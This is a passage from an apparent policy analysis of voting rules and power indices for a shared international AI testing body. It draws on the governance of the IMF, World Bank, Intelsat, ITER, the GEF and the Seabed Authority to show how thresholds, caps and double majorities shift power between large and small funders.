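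Coleman measured a member's power to prevent action as $\eta_i/\omega$, the share of passing coalitions that would fail without it. The power to initiate action is $\eta_i/(2^n-\omega)$, the share of failing coalitions that would pass if the member joined. Under a simple majority, the large funder has 97% on both measures. At a two-thirds threshold, its power to prevent action is 100%, but its power to initiate action falls to 49%, and then to 6% at 85%. A small funder's power to prevent action rises from 3% under a simple majority to 71% at the 85% threshold.

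A large funder should therefore want a low voting threshold if it wants to start an expensive programme of tests on biological weapons, and a high one if it mainly wants to stop the body from examining its own national champion.

### The American veto at the IMF

All the IMF's powers ultimately belong to its Board of Governors, which has one governor for each of the 191 members, usually a finance minister or central bank governor. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the weighted votes. Petróczy (2025) calculates in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* that the United States has 23.3% of the Banzhaf power on these decisions, with 16.5% of the votes. Every other large member has a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. Japan, for example, has 6.1% of the votes and 5.5% of the power. When the smaller members vote at random, their votes tend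 to cancel out, so the one very large bloc often decides the outcome. Leech found the same pattern with the 1999 vote shares.

The 85% threshold for changing quotas also applies to some other major decisions, and it gives the United States a veto that no other single member has. The United States had wanted a veto since the founding negotiations in the 1940s, when it expected to have 33% of the votes and proposed a threshold of 80%. According to Leech, members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in 1969 so that the United States could reduce its contribution and keep its veto.

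As with the increase agreed in 2023, the United States held up an earlier reform without voting against it. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double members' quotas and shift some votes towards emerging economies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2012), key parts needed formal acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. The Bretton Woods Project's *Cosmetic changes to IMF governance* (2012) reported that members missed the October 2012 target because the US administration had failed to get approval from Congress, and that the Treasury still hadn't sent Congress the legislation by the end of November. The changes took effect only in January 2016. *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, from the Bretton Woods Committee, an American group that supports the IMF, attributes the delay to a five-year struggle between the president's administration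 and Congress. A country's legislature can therefore hold its veto, and other governments may have negotiated with officials who couldn't guarantee its approval.

John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the founding talks, thought the Americans were making a mistake. In 1943 he told the House of Lords that a four-fifths rule might let the gold-producing countries stop the United States from changing the gold value of its own currency. He argued that a high threshold would help other countries block American proposals as much as it would help the United States block changes.

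Leech's figures support Keynes on the arithmetic. Under a simple majority in 1999, the United States had a 76% power to prevent action and the same power to initiate it. Under an 85% majority, its power to initiate action fell to about 0.001%, while its power to prevent action rose to 100%, barely above Japan's 99.8%. Smaller members can also block the United States if they combine more than 15% of the votes. On the current votes in Petróczy's table, Japan, China and Germany together have 17.5%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.1%, and adding Indonesia would take them to 15.1%.

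Leech concludes that the United States would have more influence if the IMF took every decision by simple majority. This is less convincing as advice because Leech treats the power to start something and the power to stop it as equally valuable, but a country that already likes most of the IMF's rules has more to lose from change than to gain. The United States also benefits from having both thresholds, since it has outsized power over ordinary decisions and can veto changes to the rules.

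Founders who want power to match vote shares can adjust either the votes or the threshold. Leech calculated that for the United States to have 17.55% of the power, its share of the votes in 1999, it would need only 14.1% of the votes under a simple majority but almost 70% under the 85% rule, so no single set of votes would give it that power under both rules. Petróczy keeps the votes fixed and finds that a threshold of about 58% would bring the whole membership's power closest to its vote shares, with the United States at 16.9%. The drawback is that only 26% of possible coalitions could then pass a proposal.

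In the eleven-vote example, the large funder's Banzhaf index is closest to its 45.5% share of the votes when a decision needs eight votes, while its Shapley-Shubik index is closest when a decision needs nine, so founders could choose the index that supports the threshold they already prefer.

### Countries without a seat of their own

The IMF's Executive Board handles daily business. According to the IMF, it has 25 directors, each elected by a single country or by a group of countries called a constituency. A director who represents several countries must cast all their votes together, even if the countries disagree.

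Leech and Leech asked what would happen if each constituency decided by majority vote how its director should vote. Using votes from 2003, they found that Italy, Canada, Switzerland, Brazil and India each had more than half the votes in their constituency, so the other members had no power. Some countries had no power even in constituencies where no member had a majority. One constituency contained Spain with 30,739 votes, Venezuela with 26,841, Mexico with 26,108 and five Central American countries with 9,301 between them. A majority needed 46,495. Any two of the three big members could reach that, but one big member with all five small ones could not, so the Central American countries were in the same position as Luxembourg. In total, 41 countries were powerless.

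To measure a country's power over the Board's decisions, Leech and Leech multiply its power inside its constituency by the constituency's power on the Board. The biggest gainers included Belgium, which had 2.1% of the IMF's votes but led a constituency with 5.1%. France and Britain each had their own director and 4.95% of the votes.

Leech and Leech (2012), in *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, repeated the exercise for votes before and after the reforms of that period and found the overall effects "disappointingly small". But changes can matter a good deal within a constituency. In the 2003 calculation, Argentina had 75% of the power in its group of six. The *Constituency List* (2026) of the Development Committee, a joint committee of IMF and World Bank members, puts Argentina with Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Based on the votes in Petróczy's table, Argentina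 now has 41.6% of that group's votes and 24 of its 52 swings, or 46%. Chile and Peru have eight swings each, although Chile has over a quarter more votes than Peru. The other three have four each.

Constituencies usually settle matters informally rather than by the rule these results describe, and some rotate the director's job between countries. Leech and Leech call their model stylised and partly intend it as a proposal for more democratic constituencies. Still, the IMF's articles require a majority of the votes cast when a constituency replaces a director who leaves more than 90 days before the end of a term. A small country that disagrees with its director also has no formal way to move its votes elsewhere until the next election.

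In July 2024 the governors approved a 25th seat on the IMF's executive board for Sub-Saharan Africa, which has 45 member countries, according to Business Today NG's *IMF expands executive board to 25*. The seat doesn't add any votes, but it gives the region another director and each of its directors fewer countries to represent. That may matter more than extra votes would, because the board seldom votes.

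A shared AI body with seven members wouldn't need constituencies, but one with thirty might. Suppose three of the small funders in the eleven-vote example shared a director and decided by majority among themselves. Two of them, paying $20 million together, would then control all three votes, even if the third government disagreed. Letting directors split their votes would prevent this.

### Coalitions and coin tosses

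In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object that power indices either ignore members' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results. The eleven-vote example shows how much preferences can matter even when the votes and the threshold stay the same. Under a simple majority, the large funder has 83.8% of the Banzhaf power if every coalition is equally likely. But if the six small funders always vote together, they have six votes, so the large funder never has a swing and its power is zero. If instead one small funder always follows the large one, that pair has six votes and the other five small funders have no power.

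Garrett and Tsebelis argue in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* that if all outcomes are treated as equally likely, the conclusions depend heavily on how the outcomes are divided up. This is why the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik figures differ, and neither index's assumption is obviously the neutral one. The Banzhaf index treats each small funder's vote as a separate coin toss, so all six end up on the same side only 3% of the time. The Shapley-Shubik index implies that every number of supporters from zero to six is equally likely, so all six end up on the same side 29% of the time and the large funder matters less.

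Coin tosses are a bad model of IMF voting. On Leech's figures, random voting would produce an 85% majority about once in 80,000 attempts. Yet the 2023 quota increase won almost 93% of the votes, and the new African seat also cleared 85%. Members negotiate beforehand, and proposals that would fail rarely reach a vote. A Coleman score near zero is therefore a poor guide to how often a body will pass proposals. It is better evidence of how many members can demand something in return for their support.

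Leech replies that this criticism attacks a straw man, because the indices are meant for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. A constitution should perhaps treat members alike when nobody knows what they will disagree about in twenty years. This defence is reasonable but only partial for an AI body, because its founders would already know which governments share intelligence with each other and which have large AI companies. They could guess some of the likely blocs and repeat the swing count for each, which takes minutes for seven members.

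Building preferences into the index itself is harder. Petróczy describes work by Aleskerov and colleagues that treated coalitions between politically and economically close countries as more likely. At an 85% threshold, the constituency of the Netherlands came out as more powerful than the United States. This is strange because only the United States has a veto, and it gives some support to the complaint about unstable results.

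Garrett and Tsebelis's other objection is that the indices leave out who sets the agenda. A swing is a response to a proposal somebody else has already written. Under a simple majority, the large funder could pass a different budget with each of its six possible partners, and whoever drafts the budget can choose among them. The indices also cover only yes-or-no votes. Suppose the AI body has three candidates for director, the large funder backs one with its five votes, and all six small funders prefer either of the others. If the candidate with the most votes wins, the large funder's choice is elected in 50 of the 64 ways the small funders can divide between their two candidates, and another 12 produce a tie. With a run-off between the top two, the small funders could unite in the second round and win six votes to five. Petróczy cites simulations by Mayer and Napel with a similar result for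 choosing the IMF's managing director, in which the United States did best when the candidate with the most votes won outright.

### Boards that seldom vote

A more basic objection is that there may be no votes to analyse. Forethought notes that the IMF's Executive Board tries to reach consensus and rarely holds formal votes. Leech accepts this but argues that members bargain knowing who would win a vote, so they don't need to hold one. Large shareholders can influence a company's managers in much the same way without forcing a ballot.

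Leech and Leech make the argument more plausible by citing an account from the political scientist Ngaire Woods. According to this account, somebody keeps an informal tally during Board discussions of the weighted votes behind each speaker's position, and the Board has a "consensus" once the tally reaches the required majority. If so, reaching consensus is close to holding a weighted vote.

But there could also be no votes because members were deferring to good arguments, or to whoever had brought the best-prepared paper, as may have happened with American drafts in the international network of AI testing institutes. The indices can't distinguish between these explanations because they are calculated only from the voting rules, not from how members behave.

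The voting rule's effect on bargaining would probably be clearest in budget negotiations. Under a simple majority, the large funder in the eleven-vote example can offer $2 million for one small funder's favourite project, and that government knows another will probably accept if it refuses. At two-thirds, the large funder needs three partners, so each can ask for more. At 85%, it needs five of the six, so any two small funders can hold out together until they get what they want.

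## Rules that protect smaller contributors

Raising the threshold helps small funders hold out for concessions, but it can also give the large funder a veto. Existing organisations use several other rules that strengthen small members, and some of these avoid the veto problem. Some rules help small members much more than others. Basic votes, perhaps the best-known rule, would not change any outcome in the seven-member body.

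### Basic votes and caps

At the IMF's level of about 5.5%, basic votes would reduce the large funder's vote share by less than two percentage points. The large funder would still need one partner for a simple majority, and all six small funders would have to unite to outvote it. Thresholds of 60%, two-thirds, three-quarters and 85% would also produce the same results with or without these basic votes. The large funder would need a second partner for a simple majority only if basic votes exceeded 17.5% of the total, about three times the IMF's level.

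A cap directly reduces the largest member's votes. Intelsat capped votes at 40% and split any excess equally among the other governors on its board, according to the text reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency. This helped the smallest governors most, proportionally. If a member entitled to 50% sat on a board with 20 others, each of the others would gain half a percentage point. A governor with 1% would rise to 1.5%, while one with 10% would rise only to 10.5%.

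In the eleven-vote example, a 40% cap cuts the large funder from 5 votes to 4.4 and raises each small funder from 1 to 1.1. The large funder and one partner then have 5.5 votes, exactly half, so the large funder needs a second partner for a majority. The large funder now has 56 swings and each small funder has six, so the large funder's Banzhaf power falls from 83.8% to 60.9%.

This result depends on the exact cap. With a 41% cap, the large funder and one partner would have 50.8% of the votes, and the cap would change nothing. With a 39% cap, any five small funders would have 50.8%, enough to outvote the large funder and the sixth together, and the large funder's Banzhaf power would fall to 45.5%. Founders should count the swings for their actual members before agreeing on a round number.

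A cap on votes also gives the large funder a reason to pay less. With a 40% cap and a $100 million budget, it could cut its contribution from $50 million to $40 million and still have 40% of the votes. Intelsat was less exposed to this problem because a member's investment depended on how much it used the satellites.

### Double majorities

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) funds environmental projects, mostly in developing countries. If its Council cannot reach consensus, any Council member can demand a formal vote. Under the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a decision then needs the support of both 60% of the participating countries and countries that have made 60% of all contributions since the fund began. More than 40% of the countries can therefore block a decision together, however little they have contributed,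 and so can donors that have given more than 40% of the money. A Council member who represents several countries can cast each country's vote separately, which IMF directors cannot do.

A simpler double majority for the AI body would require six of the eleven votes and four of the seven members. The large funder would then need three partners instead of one. It would have 41 of the 107 swings and each small funder 11, so its Banzhaf power would be 38.3%. A two-thirds threshold would also require it to find three partners, so the two rules may look equally strict to a negotiator. But small funders should prefer the double majority, because the two-thirds threshold gives the large funder a veto, while the double majority lets the six small funders pass a proposal without it.

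The percentages matter as much as the principle of counting both votes and members. If the AI body copied the GEF's 60% figures, a proposal would need seven of the eleven votes and five of the seven members. The large funder would regain its veto, although any three small funders could also block a proposal. With a higher vote threshold, the member requirement can become redundant. Forethought reports that the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries needs three-fifths of its members with four-fifths of the votes to amend its rules. In the AI body, four-fifths of the votes would mean nine, and any group with nine votes would already include the required five members.

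Double majorities make it harder to pass anything. The simple version allows 43 of the 128 possible coalitions to pass a proposal, compared with 64 under a simple majority of votes. Double majorities also favor any funder that can add members to its side. The EU counts as one member of ITER, but if a shared AI body counted members, EU governments would have a good reason to join separately. The large funder could also encourage friendly governments to join for token payments. With five such allies, it would again need only one of the original six small funders.

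### Making the largest member find partners

Intelsat's early rules addressed a harder case, because the United States alone had a majority of the votes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 14 kinds of decision, including major budget categories, large contracts and satellite launches, for which the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 out of 100. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, as Forethought points out, so the United States needed at least one European vote. The United States also had a veto, since the other members' votes could never add up to its own plus 12.5.

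If Intelsat's members had not reached a decision after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions on the type of satellites, budgets, contracts and launches fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. The United States could then go ahead with its non-European allies, so European governments could delay these decisions but not stop them for good. In the eleven-vote example, this rule would require seven votes for the first 60 days and six afterwards. The large funder would need two partners at first and one after the deadline. The six small funders could also outvote it after the deadline if they voted together.

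CERN uses a comparable delay. Under the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), certain proposals need a positive recommendation from its Finance Committee. A proposal that doesn't get one goes back for changes or further discussion. If the Committee fails to support it a second time, the Council can vote on it anyway. The delay gives a minority time to bargain or find allies without letting it hold up the work indefinitely, but a patient majority can wait it out. An AI body would also need a much shorter period than 60 days for decisions about testing a model before its release.

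Intelsat's permanent agreement used a different method to deny the United States a veto. Substantive decisions needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes. On its own, this rule would have let a member with 40% of the votes block any substantive decision. But the board could also pass a decision if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their share of the votes. The same alternative applied to the quorum, so the United States couldn't stop a meeting by staying away.

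The board was meant to have about twenty governors, apart from a few who represented regional groups. In the seven-member AI body, "all but three" would mean any four members, and the weighted votes would no longer matter. An "all but one" rule would be closer to the original and, combined with a two-thirds threshold, would produce the same outcomes as the double majority of six votes and four members.

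### Chambers and class votes

The Seabed Authority's Council has 36 members and four chambers. One chamber has four large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, another has four of the largest investors in seabed mining, and a third has four major exporters of the same minerals from land. The fourth is made up of the developing countries elected to the remaining seats. A majority of any chamber can block a decision, so three exporters can stop one that the other 33 members want.

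The chambers protect economic interests, which may belong to rich or poor countries. An AI body could separate governments that have frontier AI companies from those that don't, and put companies or foundations in separate chambers. A company chamber would be a bad idea for decisions about testing, since three companies in a chamber of four could block evaluations of their own products. Fixed chambers also become outdated as countries' industries change.

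Under Britain's Companies Act, a company that wants to change the rights attached to one class of shares normally needs the consent of holders of three-quarters of that class. A founding agreement could give small funders a similar class vote on changes to their votes or payments, while all funders vote together on ordinary decisions.

The wording of a class vote can change how much power a large funder has. Suppose a proposal needs six of the eleven votes and must not be opposed by a majority of the small funders, as in the Seabed Authority's rule. A three-to-three split among the small funders does not block the proposal, so the large funder needs three partners and has 38.3% of the Banzhaf power. If a majority of the small funders must instead approve the proposal, the large funder needs four partners and its power falls to 24.1%.

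The table compares these rules in the eleven-vote example. "Impossible" means that the large funder has a veto.

| Rule | Large funder's Banzhaf power | Small funders needed to block it | Small funders needed to pass something without it | Coalitions that can pass a proposal (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, with or without IMF-level basic votes | 83.8% | 6 | 6 | 64 |
| 40% cap | 60.9% | 5 | 6 | 58 |
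| 39% cap | 45.5% | 5 | 5 | 64 |
| Intelsat's 1964 rule, first 60 days | 65.5% | 5 | Impossible | 57 |
| Double majority (6 votes, 4 members) | 38.3% | 4 | 6 | 43 |
| Approval by a majority of small funders | 24.1% | 3 | 6 | 23 |
| GEF percentages | 26.8% | 3 | Impossible | 22 |
| Unanimity | 14.3% | 1 | Impossible | 1 |

### ITER's reserved matters

Founders can also protect small members by listing decisions as reserved matters, which need a higher threshold or unanimity. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* lists 26 powers of the ITER Council and requires unanimity for 12 of them. These include appointing the director-general, setting the total budget for each phase, changing how members share the costs and admitting new members. Members must also agree unanimously on the weighted voting system.

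ITER does not require unanimity for its annual programme or annual budget. Members can settle both by weighted vote, but have to stay within the total they agreed unanimously. The same rules in an AI body would protect a small funder's money much better than its research priorities. The funder could refuse to pay more than it had promised, but could lose the vote on what the body studied that year.

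Requiring a unanimous vote to admit new members would stop the large funder from filling the body with allies. But requiring one to appoint the director would let any $10 million funder keep the post empty until it got something else it wanted. The founding agreement could limit the damage by letting a deputy take over, or by carrying over last year's budget if members can't agree on a new one. Either default would favour some members. Carrying over the budget, for example, helps those that already like the programme and, because AI changes quickly, could leave staff testing mainly for last year's dangers.

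Some ITER decisions require the consent of only the members concerned, so other members cannot veto them. For example, the Council needs this consent to change which member supplies which components. An AI body could likewise require a member's consent before moving work out of that member's data centre. It would have to define "concerned" narrowly, or a government could claim a veto over tests of its national champion.

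Decisions about public health, safety, licensing and environmental protection at ITER need the consent of the EU, the host. This rule adds to the power of the member with the most votes. It would help a small contributor only if that contributor hosted the site. A shared AI body that kept unreleased models or dangerous biological material in a secure building would probably need some form of host consent. The agreement should limit this requirement to decisions covered by written safety and security laws, because a host could otherwise describe almost any decision as a security matter.

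### New money and departures

Small funders can lose influence without any change to the voting rules if the large funder pays for an expansion. Suppose the AI body needs an extra $22 million. If the large funder pays all of it, its contribution rises to $72 million out of $132 million, which gives it 54.5% of the votes. A pre-emption right would prevent this by letting every member contribute in proportion to its current share before anyone could pay more. Each small funder could then pay $2 million to keep its 9.1% of the votes. Companies commonly give existing shareholders a similar right when they issue new shares.

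Intelsat had something close to a pre-emption right in 1964. Its founders expected to spend $200 million on the satellite system. If they needed more, each member could choose whether to pay its share of the extra cost, and the others could take up whatever it declined. Members' quotas, and therefore their votes, then changed to match what they had contributed. The right is of little use to a government that can't find the money in time, and makes it harder to bring in a new member with a large contribution.

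A British court can also order a company's majority shareholders to buy out a minority shareholder they have treated unfairly, usually at what the court considers a fair price. Work by Daßler and colleagues suggests that weak states value exit clauses too, but a right to leave does not by itself entitle a member to payment.

ITER's members could not withdraw during the agreement's first ten years. A member that leaves now still owes its full contribution to construction, and its share of decommissioning if it leaves while the reactor is operating. The withdrawal clause doesn't apply to the host. Under Intelsat's 1964 rules, members could leave on three months' notice but had to pay what they already owed plus an agreed sum towards future costs under existing contracts. With the governing committee's approval, a member could also transfer its rights and obligations to someone else, which is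 the closest of these arrangements to selling shares.

For a testing organisation, a fair exit price should probably exclude money already spent on salaries and computing. If the body still has a secure building and equipment worth $55 million, a departing small funder could claim $5 million, which the others could probably pay. The large funder could claim $25 million and would also stop contributing its $50 million a year. An unlimited right to a refund would therefore strengthen the large funder's threat to leave. The founders could spread the refund over several years, or offer it only to members outvoted on a change to the founding agreement.

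### Blocking and starting

These rules mostly help small funders block proposals. In the table, the number of small funders needed to block the large one falls from six to three, or to one under unanimity. Under the 39% cap, five small funders can pass a proposal without the large one. Under the other rules, it still takes all six, or the large funder has a veto. If two small funders worry about a risk that the other five members want to ignore, none of the rules in the table would let those two get it studied.

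If any two of the seven members could pass a decision, 120 of the 128 possible coalitions could act, and their decisions could conflict. For example, one pair could appoint a director and another pair could appoint someone else. Evaluations don't conflict in this way, because the body can run two different evaluations if it has enough staff and money. Giving a minority the right to start work is therefore practical for individual tests, but not for decisions that can have only one outcome, such as the total budget.

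Several organisations give minorities a weaker protection, the right to have a matter discussed. CERN's Council must hold an extraordinary session if at least five member states ask, but adopting a new programme still takes two-thirds of all member states. Shareholders with 5% of the votes can generally make a British company's directors call a meeting. Under the same rule, one small funder could call a meeting of the AI body's board, though it might then lose the vote by ten to one.

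At the GEF, any four of the 32 Council members can demand that the Council review a project they think breaks the fund's rules. The project can then proceed only if the Council finds that it complies, so the main effect of the demand is to stop the project during the review.

GEF meetings also have an elected co-chair, who leads discussions of subjects such as evaluation and the administrative budget. The position alternates between countries that receive GEF money and countries that don't. A similar arrangement could help small funders of an AI body if their proposals never reached the board, though it wouldn't give them money to carry the proposals out.

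### Nauru's deadline

The Seabed Authority gave individual states an unusually strong right to set a deadline for regulations. A state whose company intends to apply for permission to mine can ask the Council to finish the necessary regulations, and the Council then has two years to adopt them. Nauru used this rule in mid-2021. But *A “Deadline” Expires*, from RIFS, a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, explains that the regulations need consensus. Any Council member could therefore prevent the Council from meeting the deadline.

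The deadline passed on 9 July 2023, and Nauru (2023) called the Council's failure to adopt the rules a breach of its obligations. Under the treaty, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application even if the regulations are unfinished. *Obstacles remain to developing robust comprehensive deep sea mining rules*, by the environmental research organisation IISD, reports that the Council adopted a decision on how to interpret and apply this provision when the deadline expired. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that three years later, members still had no mining code, the Authority had not authorised any commercial mining, and negotiations were due to continue into 2027.

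The delay may have been good for the environment. More than 40 governments support a moratorium on mining in international waters, according to the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). But the delay also shows that a right to start work is worth little if everyone else has to agree before the work can finish. A small funder with a right to order an evaluation would also need staff, money and a default outcome that didn't depend on another vote.

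The Authority has a more effective rule for individual applications. If its expert commission recommends a plan of work, the Council normally has 60 days to reject it, and the plan goes ahead if the Council does nothing. Rejection needs two-thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber. Two supporters in a chamber of four can therefore block a rejection and let the plan go ahead, whereas a minority can usually only stop things from being done.

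An AI body could let a scientific panel recommend evaluations in the same way, and each would go ahead unless the board rejected it by a double majority. This would give the panel a great deal of power, so the main dispute might become who is appointed to it. Wolfrum (1995) describes a similar separation at the Authority, where many decisions need two organs, one with the right to propose and the other with the power to make the final decision.

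### A right to order an evaluation

National law offers better precedents than international organisations for letting a minority order work without the majority's approval. A quarter of the members of Germany's parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. In Britain, shareholders with 10% of a company's shares can require an audit even when the company is small enough to be exempt. Both rights produce information but leave the majority free to decide what to do about it, which probably makes them easier for a majority to accept.

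ITER's treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor of the organisation's management every two years, and to give the assessor full access to staff and records. No member has to win a vote for the assessment to take place, but the Council decides its scope, so a majority could keep the assessor away from an awkward subject.

For the seven-member body, the founders could let any two members order an evaluation costing up to $3 million, with each member allowed to sign one request a year. That would allow at most three requests a year, costing no more than $9 million, or 8% of the budget. The two members would choose which risk to evaluate, and the staff would choose the method. If the founders thought two signatures were too few, they could require three, which would limit the body to two requests a year.

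Members could misuse this right. Two governments could repeatedly order tests of a rival country's models, or a government could act for a national AI company that wanted a competitor examined. The limit of one signature a year reduces this risk, and the staff could refuse a request that repeated recent work. A $3 million order also accomplishes little if the developer won't supply the model.

A guaranteed budget share suits slower research better. The American agencies that funded the Human Genome Project set aside 3% to 5% of their annual budgets for the project to fund studies of ethical, legal and social questions. The AI body could reserve 10% of its budget, or $11 million, for projects chosen by a committee in which every member had one vote. Four small funders could then start a research project even if the large funder opposed it, and nobody would have to bargain for the money each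 year.

When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Intelsat's managers had to try to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. This rule influenced which countries' companies received the money but gave their governments no more say over what Intelsat built. Small funders of an AI body who settled for contracts at home might be giving up the more valuable right to choose a project.

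A reserved share has drawbacks. If no good proposals arrive, the committee may spend the money on poor ones to avoid losing it. The majority may also treat the 10% as all that minority concerns deserve, and refuse to discuss them when it allocates the other 90%. The founders could let unspent money return to the common budget after two years. This would discourage waste, but it would also tempt a majority to delay projects until the money returned.

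### What large funders will accept

Every protection reduces what the large funder gets for its $50 million, and the funder can respond by paying less, leaving or never joining. The Seabed Authority's early history suggests that never joining is a serious possibility. By July 1994, 61 states, nearly all of them developing countries, had ratified the Law of the Sea treaty, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). A revision of the treaty's seabed rules that month helped bring in most industrial countries. The Authority's members now include 171 states and the EU.

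The United States is still outside the International Seabed Authority and has begun its own process for licensing mining in international waters. In October 2026 The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* compared the size of the American claims with that of the areas the Authority has licensed. Better voting terms might not have prevented this, because the United States had other objections. But the Authority's slow negotiations have probably made an alternative more attractive to mining companies. A large funder of a deadlocked AI body could similarly move its testing to its own national institute.

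Intelsat is a more encouraging case for small funders. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. So in 1964 it accepted the rule on extra votes and promised to renegotiate the whole arrangement later, even though it expected to lose influence. A government that could run every AI test at home might similarly accept a double majority if it needed access to foreign companies' models or wanted other governments to believe the results.

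## What IMF and World Bank records show about votes and priorities

The United States is the largest shareholder at both the IMF and the World Bank, and decades of lending records show that countries on good terms with it tend to get loans more easily or with fewer conditions. Whether American votes are the reason is much less clear, because the United States also hosts both headquarters, supplies many of the staff and can threaten to withhold money. Founders of a shared AI body need to know which of these sources of influence matter, because a voting rule can do little about some of them.

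### Votes, pressure and anticipation

If the large funder in the eleven-vote example wants to move $20 million from research on faked images to tests of hacking skill, and next year's budget does so, the change could have come about in several ways. The funder may have found one partner and won the vote. It may have called the director beforehand and hinted that its legislature was losing patience. Or the staff may have drafted the budget that way unprompted, because they know who pays 45% of the bills, or because many of them used to work for that funder's agencies and share its worries.

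The budget looks the same whether a funder wins a vote, threatens by telephone to pay less, or has staff who anticipate what it wants. Requiring a double majority would make the vote harder to win. It would do less to prevent threats, since a funder can threaten to pay less however few votes it has, and almost nothing to stop staff from anticipating the funder's wishes.

Researchers can sometimes tell these explanations apart. American vote shares change slowly, so influence from votes alone should be roughly constant from year to year, and Japan and the large European shareholders should have some too. Pressure takes effort, so it should appear mainly where the United States has a lot at stake. Anticipation should have small effects on many ordinary decisions, including ones that no government cared about. None of these tests is conclusive, partly because researchers rarely know what the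 United States wanted in a particular case and usually have to use a rough substitute, such as how often the borrower votes with it at the United Nations.

### Loans to Security Council members

The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten temporary ones, which must leave after two years. Countries in the same region often take turns, so a poor country can become important to the United States for reasons that have little to do with its economy. In *Global horse trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) used these temporary seats to test whether political importance brings IMF loans.

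Dreher and colleagues' data cover 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council took part in IMF programmes 34% of the time, compared with 28% for other countries. When they controlled for fixed differences between countries, the gap fell from 6 percentage points to 4.2. The gap remained under many combinations of economic and political controls, but only for low- and middle-income countries. It disappeared in the first year after a country left the Council.

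IMF borrowers promise to make policy reforms, called conditions, in return for loans. In 206 loan agreements with 38 countries between 1997 and 2003, Council members had 17 conditions on average and other borrowers had 21. After controlling for other factors, the difference was about three conditions. This result is less certain because few of the 38 countries served on the Council in those years. Council members' loans were no larger than other countries', although individual cases can suggest otherwise. For example, Zimbabwe borrowed SDR 38 million in 1981 and SDR 300 million in 1983, when it was on the Council.

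Paying for these countries' votes is odd, because all ten temporary members together have less than 2% of the Council's voting power on the Shapley-Shubik index, according to a calculation that Dreher and colleagues cite. They suggest that the United States wants both spare votes in case a supporter defects and the legitimacy of broad Council support, which makes a military campaign easier to defend at home. Power indices don't measure legitimacy. The large funder of an AI body might similarly want all six small funders to endorse a worrying test result, even if it needed only one of their votes.

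The study can't show who started the bargaining. Council members may simply have applied for more loans because they expected approval. The effect was also no stronger for countries closer to the United States or in years when the Council was in the news more, which fits poorly with vote buying. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence of a trade because it examines how temporary members actually voted between 1960 and 2015. Allies that voted with the United States received more American aid. Countries less close to it received IMF loans when they voted the same way, and members that voted against it received neither. This makes a bargain more likely, but a bargain over a loan could depend on American votes at the IMF or on private conversations with its management.

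### Pressure before the board meets

Randall Stone, a political scientist, argues that the IMF has two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. Under the formal rules, only the managing director can propose a decision to the board, and no country has enough votes to control the outcome alone. Informally, the United States often intervenes before the managing director has made a proposal, according to PONARS Eurasia's summary of Stone's book *Controlling Institutions*. The directors may therefore have little left to decide when they meet.

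In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone tested this argument using the IMF's records of loan conditions from 1992 to 2002. American influence limited the conditions only for important countries that were vulnerable enough to call on it. In ordinary cases, the IMF's staff had broad authority over the terms. Pressure explains this pattern better than votes do, since the United States has the same votes however important the borrower is. But the statistics show only the lenient terms, not the conversations that supposedly produced them. For a later study by the IMF's evaluation office, Stone interviewed officials and consulted internal documents.

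Other members have a reason to put up with this, because a country that could act alone can't credibly promise to obey rules that go badly against it on something it cares about. Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* that members therefore leave powerful states an informal way to get what they need, and that the organisation loses legitimacy when those states abuse that privilege. If this is right, capping the large funder's votes at 40% might mainly move its influence into private conversations. Small funders could still be better off, because a funder that has to ask for favours probably can't ask often.

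The timing of American influence also suggests that votes don't fully explain it. In *World Bank Independence* (2001, revised 2005), Fleck and Kilby studied the Bank's lending to 110 countries from 1968 to 2002 and found that American interests had a significant effect, which varied between presidents. In *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (2016), Kersting and Kilby re-examined four earlier studies and found that the evidence of American influence came from years of divided government, when the president's party did not control both houses of Congress. They think presidents use the Bank more when they have less control over American aid.

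The American vote share doesn't rise when voters elect a Congress hostile to the president. Votes may still be necessary for influence, since a government can hold them all the time and use them only when it needs to. The pattern also isn't universal. Dreher and colleagues noticed that IMF lending was more common under divided government, but the result didn't hold once they added controls.

A company may be able to influence an international organisation through its home government. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, found that when American financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, IMF programmes contained more conditions on the financial sector. This is a correlation, and a banking crisis abroad could plausibly cause both the lobbying and the conditions. But it suggests that AI companies without a vote in a shared body could still influence its decisions if a large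 funder listened to them.

### Benefits for members with few votes

Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the World Bank's board could expect more than twice as much funding from the IBRD, its main lending arm, as those without a seat. The average gain was $60 million. A developing country with 1% of the votes should gain little from a seat if influence came mainly from votes. Kaja and Werker think informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain the extra funding better than voting power does.

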